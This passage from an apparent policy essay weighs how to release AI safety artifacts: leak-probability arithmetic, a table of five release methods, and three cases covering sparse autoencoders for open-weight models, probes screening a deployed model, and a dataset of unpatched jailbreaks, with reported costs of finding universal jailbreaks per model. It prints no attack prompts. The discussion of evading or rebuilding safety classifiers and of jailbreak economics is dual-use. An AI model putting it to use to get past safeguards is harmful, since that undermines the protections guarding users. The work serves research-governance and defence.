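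Experience from other fields may be a poor guide to whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2020 argument by Shevlane and Dafoe that the answer depends on the field, and that AI shouldn't adopt software security's disclosure norms wholesale.

The value of b also falls over time as recipients leak the file. Suppose that 200 people have a copy, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any year. The chance of no leak is

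after one year: 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

after five years: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The 0.1% rate is illustrative. It happens to match NIH's recorded rate of violations, but NIH's rate is a share of approved requests and includes many incidents that weren't leaks. Real leaks also may not be independent, since a flaw in software that many recipients use could expose several copies at once.

In this example, a leak within five years is more likely than not, even though each recipient is very reliable. If the leaker posts the file publicly, anyone can copy it and the gatekeeper can't recall it, so that one leak can end the protection even if the other 199 recipients keep their promises. A private leak to one person does less damage, but that person can pass the file on.

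Sharing a file with fewer people and restricting it for less time makes a leak much less likely. With 20 recipients and a three-month restriction, the chance of no leak is about 99.5% at the same leak rate.

### Five ways to release a file

| Method | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone can check, reuse and improve the file | The developer can't take it back |
| Click-through | The developer gets a list of contacts and users accept some terms | Anyone can lie on the form |
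| Vetted download | Only people who have passed checks and signed a contract get the file | It is slow, excludes some honest researchers and still allows leaks |
| Hosted queries | The file stays with the host, which can log use and end access | It is costly, limits research methods and may reveal the file through its answers |
| Delayed release | The developer has time to fix a weakness before everyone sees it | Someone else may find the weakness first, or the developer may not fix it |

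Developers can combine these methods, for example by offering hosted queries for three months and then publishing the file. A click-through form is reasonable when a developer wants to count users or warn them about errors, but it shouldn't be the main protection for anything dangerous.

### An SAE for an open-weight model

Attackers who have the model's weights can retrain it without an SAE, and they can often rebuild the SAE too. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that training a single SAE took about 13 minutes on one H100, a powerful AI chip, in tests on two small models. *WriteSAE* (2026) reports that one SAE of a different kind took about six hours on the same chip. A full suite takes far more computing power. Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much computing power for the original Gemma Scope as for training Gemma 2 9B, one of the models the suite covers.

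A rebuilt SAE can work much like the original without containing the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens. The smaller runs often reconstructed a model's activations nearly as well as the largest. But for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features from the 5-million-token run strictly matched those from the largest run, rising to 29% for the 50-million-token run.

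An attacker who wants to change a model's behaviour may not mind which features they use, but a researcher checking a published claim about a particular feature needs the original file. Restricting access would therefore probably hinder honest researchers more than attackers, so open release is the better default. A developer could still withhold particular features, as Goodfire did, if tests showed that those features helped attackers more than ordinary retraining would.

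### A probe guarding a deployed model

Like Google, Anthropic uses probes to protect a live product. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a production-grade system in which a linear probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

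Leaking the first probe wouldn't defeat the second stage, but a leak would be more serious for a service built on an open model. The training examples that would make it easy to build a close copy are usually secret, so r may be fairly low. But D isn't zero, because outsiders can't confirm that the probe works unless they can test it.

Hosted queries with rounded scores are a good compromise. Attackers can already learn something each time the live service blocks a request, and hosted queries add a little to that. The company can also publish the probe's design, training method and error rates without the weights, as both Google and Anthropic have largely done. It could release an old probe after replacing it, unless it trained the new one on the same examples, in which case both probably have the same blind spots. Secrecy can't be the main defence, though. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge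 that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### A dataset of unpatched jailbreaks

Here M is high, but r varies widely between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's automated toolkit. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every area tested, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

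So r is probably much higher for Grok 4.5 than for the two stronger models. The estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they understate the resources a beginner would need. But some of the successful jailbreaks used techniques from public forums and code repositories, and an expert could find many more. FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks from the release.

The best approach for a hosted model is to give the prompts to the affected developers immediately, let other researchers test their defences through hosted queries, and publish after a fix or a fixed deadline. A vetted download is reasonable for the few researchers who may need the prompts themselves. Without a deadline, a company could keep an embarrassing failure secret by never fixing it. If the weakness is still dangerous when the deadline arrives, the outside panel could allow a general description and hold back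 the working prompts for another limited period.

Waiting for a fix to publish makes less sense for an open-weight model. But publication may still harm companies that offer the model as a service, so they should get some warning and time to add filters.

The table sets out how each practice could apply in the three cases. The jailbreak column assumes that the company hosts the model.

| Practice | SAE for an open-weight model | Probe guarding a deployed model | Unpatched jailbreaks |
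|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Not needed | A description of the planned tests | The model or defence the researcher will test |
| Identity and affiliation | Not needed | Verified identity; affiliation optional | Verified identity and evidence of relevant work |
| Institutional co-signature | Not needed | Not needed for hosted queries | An employer or sponsor for downloads |
| Contract | Open licence | No rebuilding the probe; freedom to publish results | No sharing of working prompts; freedom to publish results |
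| Renewal and deletion | Not needed | A review when the company replaces the probe | A fixed end date; deletion promises count for little |
| Hosted use | Optional demonstration | Main form of access | Main form of access until publication |
| Output check | Not needed | Rounded scores or yes-or-no answers | Success rates without prompts or transcripts |
| Audit | Not needed | Query logs | Query logs and test applications |
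| Shared sanctions | Not needed | For proven violations, with an appeal | For proven violations, with an appeal |
| Release | Open immediately | Weights private while the probe is in use | Delayed until a fix or deadline |
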